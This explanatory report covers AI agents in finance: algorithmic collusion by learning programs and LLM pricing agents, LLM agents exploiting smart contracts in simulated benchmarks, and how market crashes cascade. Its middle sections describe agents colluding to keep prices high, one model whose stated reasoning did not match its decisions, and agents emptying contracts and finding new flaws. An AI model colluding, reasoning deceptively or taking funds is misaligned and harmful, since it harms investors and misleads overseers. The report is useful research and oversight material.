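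Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.9, and both programs already follow the rule. Each round counts for 90% of the one before, so making £18 in every round is worth £180 in total, and making £16 is worth £160. One program's table lists the value of buying 40 after a 60p rise as £170. The program tries it and earns £20, but the price rises by 70p, so both programs will buy 40 from then on. This trial gives a value of 20 + 0.9 × 160, or £164, so the estimate falls to £169.40. More trials would bring it close to £164, well below the £180 from buying 30. The program has learned that the extra £2 isn't worth taking, though its table contains nothing about a rival or a punishment.

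This calculation shows that the rule can sustain itself, but not that two programs would learn it. Each program learns while the other is changing its behaviour, so there is no general guarantee of where they will settle, and researchers have to find out by experiment.

The best-known early experiment, a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, concerned the prices of ordinary products. *Institutional AI* (2026) includes it in a short history of the field that begins with research on electronic commerce in 1999. The study's Q-learning programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again.

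### Informed speculators in a noisy market

Financial markets are a harder test, because the price also reflects the orders of people who know nothing about the asset. A trader who sees an unexpectedly large price move can't be sure that a rival caused it.

Dou and colleagues adapted a standard model of informed trading that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each round, a new asset trades once and then pays out its true value. The model has four kinds of participant:

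- Two or more speculators know the asset's value. Each earns the difference between value and price on every share it buys.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts.
- Information-insensitive investors buy more when the price is low and less when it is high, and pay no attention to news about the asset's value.
- A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who sent them. It sets the price to keep both its pricing errors and the cost of holding shares low.

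Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program based the amount it traded on the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value.

They compared the results with two benchmarks. Under competition, each speculator maximises its own profit in the current round. In a perfect cartel, the speculators act as one firm and trade less. Researchers in this field usually measure collusion by how far average profit has moved from the first benchmark towards the second:

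Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the two-trader example, competition pays £16 and a cartel £18, so an average of £17.50 would give a Δ of 0.75. Dou and colleagues also required that each speculator could gain for one round by trading more at the others' expense, so that holding back meant resisting a temptation.

The programs earned more than the competitive profit across a wide range of markets, but their method depended on how noisy the market was.

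When there was little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the programs learned price-trigger strategies like the rule in the example. Early in training, their profit estimates for large trades were high because the other programs were acting at random. Once every program made large trades, profits fell, and so did these estimates. Occasional experiments then showed that small trades were more profitable after rounds in which the price had moved only moderately. Small trades kept the next price move moderate too, so the pattern reinforced itself. After a strong price response, large trades were still the best choice, and all the programs went back to them for a time, which punished any program that had abandoned small trades.

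This mechanism failed in noisier markets, where the programs could infer too little from the price about what the others had done. They still colluded, because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program estimates that a large order makes £16 and a small one £15. Noise traders happen to buy at the same time, the price jumps and the large order loses £44. With α at 0.1, and ignoring future rounds, the program's estimate for large orders drops to £10. It now usually places small orders and rarely tries a large one, so the estimate stays too low. If the noise traders had sold instead and the large order had made £76, the estimate would have risen to £22. The program would then have kept placing large orders until ordinary results brought the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore affects the estimates for longer than good luck does. The effect is strongest for large orders, so all the programs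 end up trading cautiously.

Dou and colleagues call the low-noise mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise one, which they also call over-pruning, "artificial stupidity". The two respond differently to changes in the market:

| Change | Price-trigger collusion | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer speculators | Stronger | Stronger |
| Less noise trading | Stronger | Weaker |
| More weight on future profit | Stronger | Little change |

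Under both mechanisms, more collusion meant less informative prices, more mispricing and less liquidity. In the two-trader example, the price closes 80p of the £1.20 gap when the traders compete and only 60p when they collude. The example holds price impact fixed, but a real market maker would adjust it. If speculators buy 80 shares on £1.20 of good news, the market maker infers about 12p of good news from an unexplained order for 8 shares. If they buy only 60, the market maker infers 16p from the same order and raises the price further, which makes trading cost more for everyone.

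### Is it collusion, and would it last?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement. That is partly a dispute about a word, since the loss of liquidity is the same whatever people call it. But over-pruning does differ from collusion in the usual sense, because no program punishes another and each has a wrong estimate of what a large order would earn. Dou and colleagues accept that it might not count as collusion in Calvano's terminology.

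The difference affects how long the high profits could last. If two over-pruned programs each buy 30 shares, a firm with a better algorithm can replace one of them, buy 40 and make £20 instead of £18 for as long as the other keeps buying 30. Price-trigger collusion is harder to disrupt because a program that trades more loses later, but it requires that programs can infer from prices what others have done. Dou and colleagues reply that their programs are fairly sophisticated, whereas earlier studies that found high profits without punishment mostly restricted what the algorithms could do. The result also held across many learning rates and speeds of experimentation, but that doesn't show it would hold against a rival with a different design.

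Slow learning is also an obstacle here. A table with 1,000 situations and 10 actions has 10,000 entries. If each needs 100 updates, training takes a million rounds, which is practical only in very fast trading or in a simulation. An agent trained in a simulation would learn to cooperate with simulated rivals, but it is much less clear whether it could then cooperate with another firm's agent, trained separately on different assumptions. Firms that bought agents from the same supplier would avoid some of this problem, but they would also be closer to an arrangement that competition law can address.

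Collusion is also harder to sustain with more traders. If ten traders instead of two share the cartel's 60 shares, each buys 6 and makes £3.60. A trader that buys 33 while the others still buy 6 makes £10.89 that day. The gain from defecting has grown from a ninth of the cooperative profit to about double it. High profits also attract new firms. If a third trader joins the two who are buying 30 shares each, and also buys 30, it makes £9 and cuts their profits from £18 to £9 each. The price then covers 90p of the gap, more than when the original two competed.

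Entry is harder when few firms have the necessary information or speed, which is plausible in some high-frequency markets. The model's design also excludes competition from outsiders who notice that prices react too little to news, because each asset lasts a single round and they have no time to buy before its value becomes public. With a share that trades for years, those outsiders could take some of the profit and make the price more accurate.

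### Language models and evidence from real markets

Experiments with language models weaken the objection about slow learning. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes one in which pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions moved those prices up or down. In another experiment, agents with automatically optimised prompts colluded stably near the monopoly price, and the collusion carried over to markets they had not seen. These agents set product prices, so the results don't show that language models would collude in a noisy financial market.

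*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studies a setting closer to an exchange, in which buyers and sellers both post prices. According to the survey, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that the tendency to collude varied between models. The effect of messaging is useful to investigators because messages leave evidence that might support a finding of agreement, so truly lawful collusion has to work without them.

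Reading an agent's written reasoning is a less reliable check. In a study of pricing agents that the survey covers, the most collusive model wrote that it intended to cooperate, but its reasoning did not faithfully reflect its decisions. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

Nobody appears to have shown algorithmic collusion between trading agents in a live financial market. Goldstein notes in slides for the 2026 talk that the data for an empirical study are not readily available. Public records generally don't identify the program behind each order, and even if they did, it would be hard to estimate what profits would have been under competition. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) points out that profits can be high for reasons other than coordination, so a finding of collusion needs several kinds of evidence.

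The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. This is consistent with algorithmic collusion, although the researchers had to infer adoption from changes in the stations' pricing.

Finance has a well-documented human case. William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. When newspapers reported the finding that May, dealers in several of the largest shares abandoned the practice almost overnight, and the gap fell by nearly half. The Justice Department later found that dealers had pressed colleagues who broke the convention to fall back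 into line. Algorithms could maintain a similar convention without leaving evidence of such pressure.

### The Bank of England's view

Hall warned about collusion in *Principals and Agents*, a speech at a workshop on quantitative finance on 11 November 2026. Jakubowski reported the warning, and the Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists the speech. Hall had already warned in 2024 that agents might collude in ways that evade detection.

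Both warnings describe a possibility, not a finding about current markets. The Financial Policy Committee's own November assessment was broader. Business Quarter reports that the assessment examined what could happen when several agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, which can cause problems with or without collusion.

### From a thin market to a sudden fall

The simulations show a lasting loss of liquidity. A market can function for years with somewhat worse prices, so predicting sudden disruption from these results requires further inference.

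A market with colluding traders would probably recover less well from a shock. Suppose panic selling pushes the price of the invented asset £1.20 below its value. Two competing traders would buy 80 shares in total and leave the price 40p below value, while two colluding traders would buy 60 and leave it 60p below. If investors have borrowed heavily, that extra 20p could trigger more margin calls. Over-pruned programs might be especially slow to correct the price, since they have learned to avoid large orders in noisy markets.

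Cooperation might also break down under stress. A burst of panic selling can move the price as much as a rival's large order would, so programs with price triggers may all switch to large trades at once. Dou and colleagues saw this switch in their simulations, but it didn't amount to a crash because their speculators know the asset's value, so larger trades push the price towards that value. In the example, the price rises by 80p instead of 60p on the same news. The Nasdaq convention also ended suddenly, and its end made trading cheaper.

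A breakdown would be more dangerous if the programs were wrong about the asset's value, as they could easily be in a real crisis. If they all made the same mistake, switching to large trades would push the price further from the asset's value, in a market that their earlier caution had made less liquid. The model doesn't cover this case, because its speculators are never wrong about the value and nobody trades with borrowed money.

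## Automated exploit discovery in decentralised finance

Decentralised finance (DeFi) comes closest to a real test of whether a program would find exploits in rules that govern real money. Simulated markets can't show this. DeFi's rules are public code, a trader can calculate what a trade will do before sending it, and usually nobody can refuse the trade.

### Smart contracts and flash loans

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and runs whenever someone sends it a valid instruction. Decentralised finance (DeFi) platforms consist of such contracts. Many of them work as exchanges in which a contract holds a pool of two assets and a formula, rather than an order book, sets the price. *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes the most common formula, which keeps the product of the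 two amounts constant.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $10,000, so the product is 10 million and a token costs about $10. If a trader pays in $10,000, the pool must keep 500 tokens to hold the product at 10 million (500 × 20,000). The trader gets the other 500 at an average of $20, and the price rises to about $40. Selling them back returns the $10,000 less fees, so the round trip loses money, as it normally does in an order book. But the trader may profit if another contract relies on the pool's price, for example to decide how much people can borrow against the token. Eisenberg's trade against Mango Markets worked on the same principle.

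The trader can borrow the $10,000 with a flash loan. A blockchain transaction can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none does. In a flash loan, a contract lends money in one step on condition that the borrower repays it by the end of the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is cancelled, including the loan. The lender therefore needs no collateral, and the borrower can take as much as the lending pool holds.

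Flash loans make failed experiments cheap. In the margin-call example, the agent lost £62 whenever the cascade didn't follow. A DeFi trader, by contrast, can write a transaction that fails unless it makes a profit, so a failed attempt costs only the transaction fee. No rival can trade between the transaction's steps, although one may take the opportunity first or change the amounts in the pool before the transaction runs.

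### Price exploits and programming errors

People use the word "hack" both for trades that exploit prices and for attacks on faulty code. In a price exploit, every function works as its designers intended, and the trader profits from the prices that the functions produce together. An attack on faulty code relies on a function that does something its designers didn't intend. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who tested AI agents on smart contracts for Anthropic, describe a function that was supposed only to estimate a user's rewards. Its developers forgot to mark it as read-only, so each use also credited the user with extra tokens.

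Only the price exploit resembles a lawful exploit in ordinary markets. Zhou and colleagues say it isn't a security attack in the traditional sense, because the trader follows the contracts' rules, though the people who supplied the money still suffer unexpected losses. The closest equivalent to faulty code would be a bug in an exchange's software, and a trader who exploited one could expect the exchange to cancel the trades.

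In practice the distinction is unclear. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 541 past DeFi exploits by the fault in the code. It attributes 32% to accounting errors, 23% to price manipulation and the rest to various missing safeguards. The scheme treats even price manipulation as a code fault. The researchers intended the categories to require no judgement, but they had to correct 141 automated annotations by hand, partly because price manipulation and accounting errors were hard to tell apart.

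One reason people dispute the "code is law" defence is that, taken literally, it would excuse even someone who empties a pool through a developer's typing mistake. Critics argue that the code is only an attempt to carry out an agreement, so its mistakes don't change what people agreed to.

### DeFiPoser

Researchers automated the search for such trades before language models could do it. Zhou and colleagues built two tools, together called DeFiPoser, that looked for profitable transactions in each new block, the batch of transactions the blockchain adds every few seconds.

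The first tool looked for profitable loops of trades. For example, if one unit of asset A buys 2 of B, one B buys 3 of C, and one C buys 0.17 of A, then trading around the loop turns 1 A into 1.02. The tool took the negative logarithm of each exchange rate, so the numbers around a profitable loop added up to less than zero and a standard algorithm could find the loop quickly. Such trades are mostly useful, because they bring prices on different exchanges into line.

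The second tool could find more complicated trades. The researchers described 96 possible actions on DeFi platforms in logical form, discarded unpromising sequences and used a theorem prover to search for amounts that would make the others profitable. The tools took an average of 6.43 and 5.39 seconds per block, less than the roughly 13.5 seconds between blocks. The researchers estimated that, over 150 days of past data, the first tool would have made about $1.64 million and the second about $620,000. Most of the strategies needed less than $60,000 of capital, or about $160 with flash loans.

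The second tool also rediscovered a trade that had taken about $480,000 from users of the lending platform bZx in February 2020. The opportunity had been open for 69 days before anyone used it. The test was retrospective, and people had modelled the relevant platforms by hand, but the tool found the sequence of steps in the trade without a description of the attack.

Zhou and colleagues also showed how a profitable trade could disrupt the blockchain itself. At the time, operators called miners used computers to compete to add blocks to Ethereum, the blockchain most of these platforms used, and earned a fixed reward for each block. A miner with 10% of the network's computing power would have had an incentive to replace a recent block and take the trade for itself if the trade was worth more than four times that reward. The tools found trades worth up to 874 times the reward. Ethereum replaced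 mining with a different system in 2022, so this threshold no longer applies.

### Agents that read the code

DeFiPoser could combine only the actions its builders had described, but a language model can read a contract's code. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built an agent called A1 that connects a language model to tools for fetching a contract's code and checking its current state. The model writes a draft exploit, and A1 runs it on a private copy of the blockchain, then reports back whether it made money and, if it failed, what went wrong. The model gets up to five attempts. The researchers ran six models twice on each of 36 past incidents.

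In December 2025 Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020. Each agent had up to 60 minutes to find a flaw and take money from a copy of the contract. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues) updated the benchmark in May 2026 with 12 newer incidents. Huang and colleagues published their own benchmark a month later. All the tests used simulated blockchains, so no real money moved.

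| Test | Result | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|
| A1, on 27 incidents from an earlier benchmark | 17 exploited (63%) by six models combined | $9.33 million, including nine other incidents |
| SCONE-bench, all 405 contracts | 207 exploited (51%) by ten models combined | $550.1 million |
| SCONE-bench, incidents after the models' training data ended | 19 exploited (56%) by three models combined | $4.6 million |
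| SCONE-bench method, on 2,849 contracts with no known flaw | 2 new flaws | $3,694 |
| SCONE-bench update, on 12 incidents reported in 2026 | All 12 exploited by Claude Mythos Preview | $35 million |
| CyberChainBench, on 200 incidents | GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% | $57.4 million |

The attempts were cheap and fast. Depending on the model, an attempt with A1 cost an average of $0.01 to $3.59 and took about 6 to 34 minutes. The best agent in CyberChainBench cost $2.39 per case.

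A few rich contracts dominate the dollar totals, so the totals are less informative than they look. Huang and colleagues found that the median attacker in their collection made $49,000, while the average was $2.1 million. One incident from 2021 accounted for $8.59 million of A1's $9.33 million. It was also one of the few in which models could still identify the flaw after the researchers removed the contract's functions, so their training data probably included accounts of it.

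An agent's skill does affect how much it takes, however. On one contract in SCONE-bench, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same flaw by attacking every pool that listed the affected token. Cheng and colleagues estimate that simulated takings have doubled every 0.7 months across Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. That estimate is based on 12 incidents, and such growth can't last long because contracts hold a limited amount of money. A simpler sign of progress is the share of incidents that agents could exploit without having seen them in training, which rose from 2% to 56% over the year to December 2025.

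### Finding a new flaw

Most of these tests use contracts that somebody has already exploited, so the agent knows there is something to find. In CyberChainBench's exploitation test, the agent also knows which function is faulty and what type of fault it has. The 43.7% figure therefore measures how well an agent profits from a known flaw, compared with the original attacker. When agents had to locate and classify the flaw themselves, the best score was 37.5%.

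The 2,849 contracts with no known flaw are a better test of discovery. Xiao and colleagues ran two models on them, and each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving an average profit of $109 per flaw. That is a poor return for an attacker, but the models were from 2025 and the researchers had done little to select promising contracts. The flaws were also real, and four days after an agent found one of them, an unrelated attacker used it to take about $1,000.

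Both new flaws were programming errors, so the result is limited evidence about lawful exploits. A1 was strong on missing permissions and faulty logic, but much weaker on exploits that required carefully shifting the amounts in a pool. These pool exploits are closer to the price strategies a trading agent would need. Some needed many steps in an exact order, with finely tuned amounts. Others were spread over several transactions, which A1's test environment didn't easily allow.

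Newer agents may have partly overcome this weakness. On CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on medium-difficulty cases, which involve multi-step trades such as those using flash loans, compared with 39.8% on easy cases. It scored 33.2% on the hardest cases, where an attack runs through several platforms.

Some evidence suggests that attackers already use these tools. In November 2025 someone exploited a rounding error in the exchange Balancer and took more than $120 million. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) cites the security firm Halborn, which reported signs that the attacker had help from an AI assistant. Such help is different from an agent finding and carrying out an exploit by itself.

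### Attackers and defenders

Defenders can run the same agents, but Gervais and Zhou argue that attackers have better incentives. Suppose one contract in 1,000 is exploitable and each scan costs $3. Finding one flaw then costs about $3,000. If an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find it first, the attacker breaks even when the flaw is worth $6,000. A defender who earns 10% of the flaw's value for reporting it breaks even at $60,000.

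This describes people who search other people's contracts for rewards. Defence has the advantage when developers scan their own contracts, because they pay a few dollars to protect everything in them. Developers also often have time to find a flaw before it is exploited. In about half of the incidents, Gervais and Zhou could measure how long the flaw had existed before the attack, and in half of those it was more than 24 days. They estimate that A1 with its best model would have beaten the real attacker in 46.5% of cases if it had started as soon as the flaw appeared, and in 21.0% if it had started a week later.

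Repairing a flaw is harder than finding it. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 wrote patches that stopped the original attack in 47.9% of cases, but about half of those patches also blocked legitimate transactions, so it fully succeeded in only 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks but kept the contract usable in only 1.1% of cases. Even a good patch often cannot be applied, because only 153 of the 541 contracts allowed developers to replace the code after release.

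### The Peraire-Bueno case

A recent prosecution tested whether exploiting the order of transactions is fraud. On Ethereum, computers called validators take turns adding a block of transactions every 12 seconds. A trading bot that detects a large upcoming purchase can profit from the order of transactions within a block by buying just before the purchase and selling just after it. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, which lets specialists assemble the blocks. An intermediary called a relay keeps each block's contents hidden until the validator has committed to it.

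US prosecutors alleged that in April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno lured trading bots into buying, exploited a bug to see the hidden block, and rearranged it to their advantage. They made $25 million in 12 seconds. Prosecutors charged them in May 2024 with wire fraud and other crimes, and said nobody had brought a federal case over this type of scheme before. The brothers' lawyers called it a legitimate trading strategy. A jury failed to reach a verdict in 2025.

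Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). She found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could affect someone's decision. The brothers had sent the relay false information, but according to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026), it had no effect on what the relay did.

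The government probably can't appeal. The Supreme Court held in 1977 that the constitutional ban on trying someone twice prevents an appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury has deadlocked. Eisenberg's acquittal on wire fraud is different because a jury had convicted him, so an appeals court could restore that verdict without a new trial.

The ruling doesn't establish that exploiting transaction order is lawful. Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or had broken laws they weren't charged under. She also noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". A case about a similar scheme on a stock exchange could therefore end differently, and other judges don't have to follow her reasoning.

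### What carries over to regulated markets

On a blockchain, loans and collateral are usually public, so a program can often calculate which positions the platform would have to sell if prices fell. An agent on a stock exchange can't test a strategy as precisely, because it sees only part of the market. Large investors hide most of their orders, and nobody publishes who has borrowed how much. In the margin-call example, the agent had to guess whether the indebted investors had spare cash.

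Failure also costs more in a regulated market. Without flash loans, an agent needs its own capital or a lender that trusts its owner, and it has to hold a position while other traders react. Even if the exploit works, the agent may not keep the profit, because exchanges can cancel some trades and brokers can freeze accounts. Brokers also know who their customers are, whereas an attacker in DeFi may be anonymous. These differences probably make many exploits unprofitable, particularly those that would immediately look suspicious.

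The skills are easier to transfer. Xiao and colleagues attribute the agents' progress to better use of tools, recovery from errors and the ability to complete longer tasks, none of which is specific to blockchains. Regulated markets also use published formulas that work somewhat like smart contracts, such as those for settlement prices, margin requirements and the membership of share indices. The gap DRW found was in one of these formulas. An agent could analyse such a formula much as it analyses a contract's code, though it would still have to predict how other traders would respond.

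The benchmarks measure how much an attacker takes but not the effects on everyone else. Gervais and Zhou put the total value in DeFi at more than $111 billion, which is small compared with the major share markets. Emptying one contract can ruin the people who put money in it without affecting prices anywhere else.

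## How one strategy grows into market disruption

A harmful trade usually hurts only the people on the other side of it. It disrupts a whole market only when it makes other people sell and their selling makes still more people sell. An agent's own order can start this, but ordinary investors, lenders and market makers do most of the selling, generally for sensible reasons.

### Price impact

In the invented order book, selling 1,000 shares at once lowered the best bid by 2%. For large orders that investors split over hours, researchers have found in many markets that price impact grows roughly with the square root of the order's size:

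*I* = *Y* × σ × √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *I* is the price change in per cent, and σ is the share's daily volatility, the size of a typical day's move. *Q* is the number of shares in the order, *V* is the total number traded on a normal day, and *Y* is a constant, usually near 1. Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa reported in 2024 that the rule fitted shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange very closely.

Suppose σ is 2%, *Y* is 1 and daily trading volume is 10 million shares. Selling 100,000 shares lowers the price by 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%. Selling a million lowers it by 0.63%, so ten times as many shares have only about three times the effect. Lowering the price by 10% would take 250 million shares, or 25 days' normal trading. The rule is based on far smaller orders, but this estimate suggests why a single seller rarely crashes a liquid market alone.

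The rule gives the impact of the whole order, however the trader splits it, and part of that impact fades afterwards. It therefore doesn't bring back the free profit from buying in small pieces and selling in one block.

It also has no term for speed, so it is less useful for a fast agent. An agent that sells a million shares in a few seconds can sell only to the bids already in the order book, and may move the price much further than 0.63%. Either way, the direct effect ends when the agent stops selling or enough buyers decide the price is too low.

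### Who sells next

Market makers often react first. They withdraw when prices move quickly, when they already hold as many shares as their risk limits allow, or when they suspect that the seller knows something they don't. Suppose they supplied half the bids at every price in the invented book and have now cancelled them. An order for 1,000 shares then uses up every bid down to £9.80 and leaves the best bid at £9.50, so it lowers the price by 5% instead of 2%. Market makers return once prices settle, or once the gap between buying and selling prices is wide enough to pay for the risk. Slower investors may also step in, but a pension fund manager can take hours to approve a purchase.

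Stop-loss orders turn a small fall into a larger one when many investors choose the same trigger price. The economist Carol Osler found that in currency markets these orders cluster near round numbers, and that prices tend to move quickly once they reach those levels. Each order can sell only once, so the selling ends when the price has passed the cluster. Professional firms build similar limits into their programs. Hall points to flash crashes in which high-frequency firms created a self-reinforcing wave of selling, and worries that the same behaviour could spread to algorithms with much larger positions.

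The amount that margin calls force investors to sell depends on how much they have borrowed. If an investor's holding is *L* times their own stake, and the lender requires them to keep that ratio, a fall of *x*% forces them to sell about (*L* − 1) × *x*% of the holding. A 2% fall therefore forces the sale of about 18% of the holding when *L* is 10, as in the earlier example, but only 2% when *L* is 2.

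Lenders also tend to demand larger stakes when prices become volatile. If a lender raises the requirement from 10% to 15%, an investor with £1,000 of their own money must cut a £10,000 holding to about £6,700, even if the price hasn't moved. Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen showed in 2009 how these sales and the loss of liquidity can make each other worse. This cycle stops when investors find spare cash, lenders agree to wait, or someone who doesn't need to borrow buys the shares.

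Some trend followers respond to a fall within minutes and others over months, so many are too slow to take part in a flash crash. A related type of fund tries to keep its risk constant. If volatility doubles, it halves its holding, whatever its managers think the shares are worth. Both groups stop selling when the price steadies or they have sold as much as their strategy requires.

The fall can spread to linked markets. If heavy selling pushes a futures contract on a share index 1% below the value of the shares, arbitrageurs buy the contract and sell the shares until the two prices match, perhaps with each down about half a per cent. This usually helps, because buyers in both markets absorb the selling. It becomes dangerous if the fall in the second market triggers margin calls there, or if investors sell a sounder asset to pay what they owe on another. Arbitrage stops when arbitrageurs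 run out of capital or no longer trust the prices, which protects the second market but removes their buying from the first.

### When a fall feeds itself

A simple model shows how these reactions combine. Suppose each 1% fall triggers sales that cause a further fall of *k*%. An initial fall of *f*% then leads to another of *kf*%, then *k*²*f*%, and so on:

total fall = *f* × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *f*/(1 − *k*), when *k* is below 1

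| *k* | Total after an initial 1% fall | Rounds until nine-tenths of it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 45 |
| 1 | No limit in the model | – |

When *k* is 0.5, the rounds shrink quickly (1%, 0.5%, 0.25%) and the total fall is twice the first. When *k* is 0.9, the total is ten times the first fall. Once *k* reaches 1, each round is at least as big as the one before, and nothing in the model ends the fall. In a real market, the fall eventually ends because the sellers run out of shares or buyers arrive.

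The total fall is most sensitive to changes in *k* when *k* is already high. Suppose *k* is 0.45, so an initial 1% fall becomes about 1.8%. If market makers withdraw and every sale moves the price twice as far, *k* rises to 0.9 and the same 1% becomes 10%. Bargain hunters lower *k*. If their purchases undo 0.3 percentage points of each 1% fall, a *k* of 0.9 drops to 0.6 and the total fall drops to 2.5%.

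Adding up the effects of separate reactions can also understate the total fall. Suppose stop-loss orders contribute 0.2 to *k*, margin calls 0.3 and trend followers 0.2. Alone, each would turn a 1% fall into less than 1.5%. Together they make *k* 0.7 and the total fall 3.3%, because each group's sales trigger sales by the others. A risk manager who tested each reaction separately would miss most of the additional fall.

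Feedback lets an agent disrupt a market by selling far fewer shares. By the square-root rule, the agent would have to sell 250 million shares to cause a 10% fall directly. If *k* is 0.9, it needs to cause only the first 1%, and feedback causes the rest. That takes 2.5 million shares, a quarter of a day's trading. The agent still needs a way to profit from the fall, such as the derivative contract in the earlier example.

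The length of each round determines whether anyone can intervene. When *k* is 0.9, most of the fall takes 22 rounds. If each round is a daily margin call, investors have about a month to find cash or buyers, but if each round takes a second, they have only 22 seconds.

The model's main weakness is that *k* isn't constant. The square-root rule implies that each extra share sold has less impact than the last, which lowers *k* as a cascade grows, but *k* rises when market makers withdraw. Nobody can look *k* up either, because it depends on who has borrowed how much and where they have set their limits. An agent's owner could therefore believe that *k* was 0.5 and find out only as prices fall that this was wrong.

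### Why AI traders might act alike

Herding can make the first fall larger and remove the buyers who would normally limit it. Suppose 100 funds each decide whether to buy or sell 10,000 of the shares in the square-root example. If they decide independently, and each is as likely to buy as to sell, most of the orders cancel out. The typical imbalance is about 100,000 shares, which moves the price by 0.2%. If all 100 use the same model and its output is a sell signal, together they sell a million shares, none of them buys, and the price falls by 0.63%.

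Hall uses Val, the imagined neural network that trades on what an asset is worth, to explain how markets could reach this state. In a long calm period, Val outperforms human traders, so investors move their money to it and the humans leave. Hall saw this happen in fast trading on economic data releases, where people once raced one another but no sensible human now tries to compete. Firms then copy whichever model design works best. Once their models can read all the available data, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different approach.

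As more money follows the same strategy, each trade earns less, and firms borrow more to keep up their returns. Then something happens that wasn't in the training data. Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its partners, which nearly collapsed in 1998 after the Russian financial crisis. The Federal Reserve had to coordinate its rescue. Human traders are less efficient, but they don't all fail together, because each understands only part of the market and they make different mistakes.

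Neural networks may also be fragile when their inputs change slightly. Hall cites an image-recognition model that correctly identified a panda, then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence after changes to the picture that no person could see. A tiny price change might similarly turn a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell", and a human supervisor would struggle to tell whether the new signal was an error or a response to something important.

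Hall calls the expected move towards greater correlation an intuition and says it isn't guaranteed. Different training data, settings and time horizons could make Val and related models as varied as human traders. New AI models might also make markets more diverse at first and less diverse afterwards, so early evidence of diversity would not rule out greater correlation later.

Central bankers have since made the argument about AI more generally. Breeden is concerned about agents that respond alike to the same prompt or trigger, so she looks beyond whether each firm uses its models well and asks whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what the models do. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed the subject on 16 November 2026 in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns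 AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr said that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more widely. He also said that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading.

In February 2025, InvestmentNews reported a warning from the Fed's Barr that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated manipulation and fuel bubbles and crashes. Agents with similar training might all find the same legal gap and use it at once, which would combine herding with the lawful exploit. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's latest Financial Stability Report named AI as a salient risk. They cited cyberattacks, the financing of AI and a slowdown in AI earnings, so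 the survey isn't evidence of herding.

The market for AI models is becoming more concentrated. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), citing an earlier speech by Breeden, reports that the top three providers account for 44% of the outside AI models at UK financial firms, up from 18% in 2022. But firms that buy the same model may give it different data and instructions, and most of these models have nothing to do with trading.

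For *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated exchange with an order book and dividends, and told language models to trade as value investors, trend followers, market makers and other types. The models kept to their assigned strategies, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible price changes. Lopez-Lira warned that similar prompts could make many traders' decisions correlated. The results also suggest that varying the instructions could reduce this risk, because the same underlying model can take opposite sides when its instructions differ. Real firms may not choose such different instructions, however, since they all want to make money.

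### Evidence that AI may herd less than people

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a classic herding experiment using language models instead of people. In the original, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset that was worth either 0 or 100. Each participant could receive a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and could see the earlier trades. The price started at 50 and moved after each trade. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four models from 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

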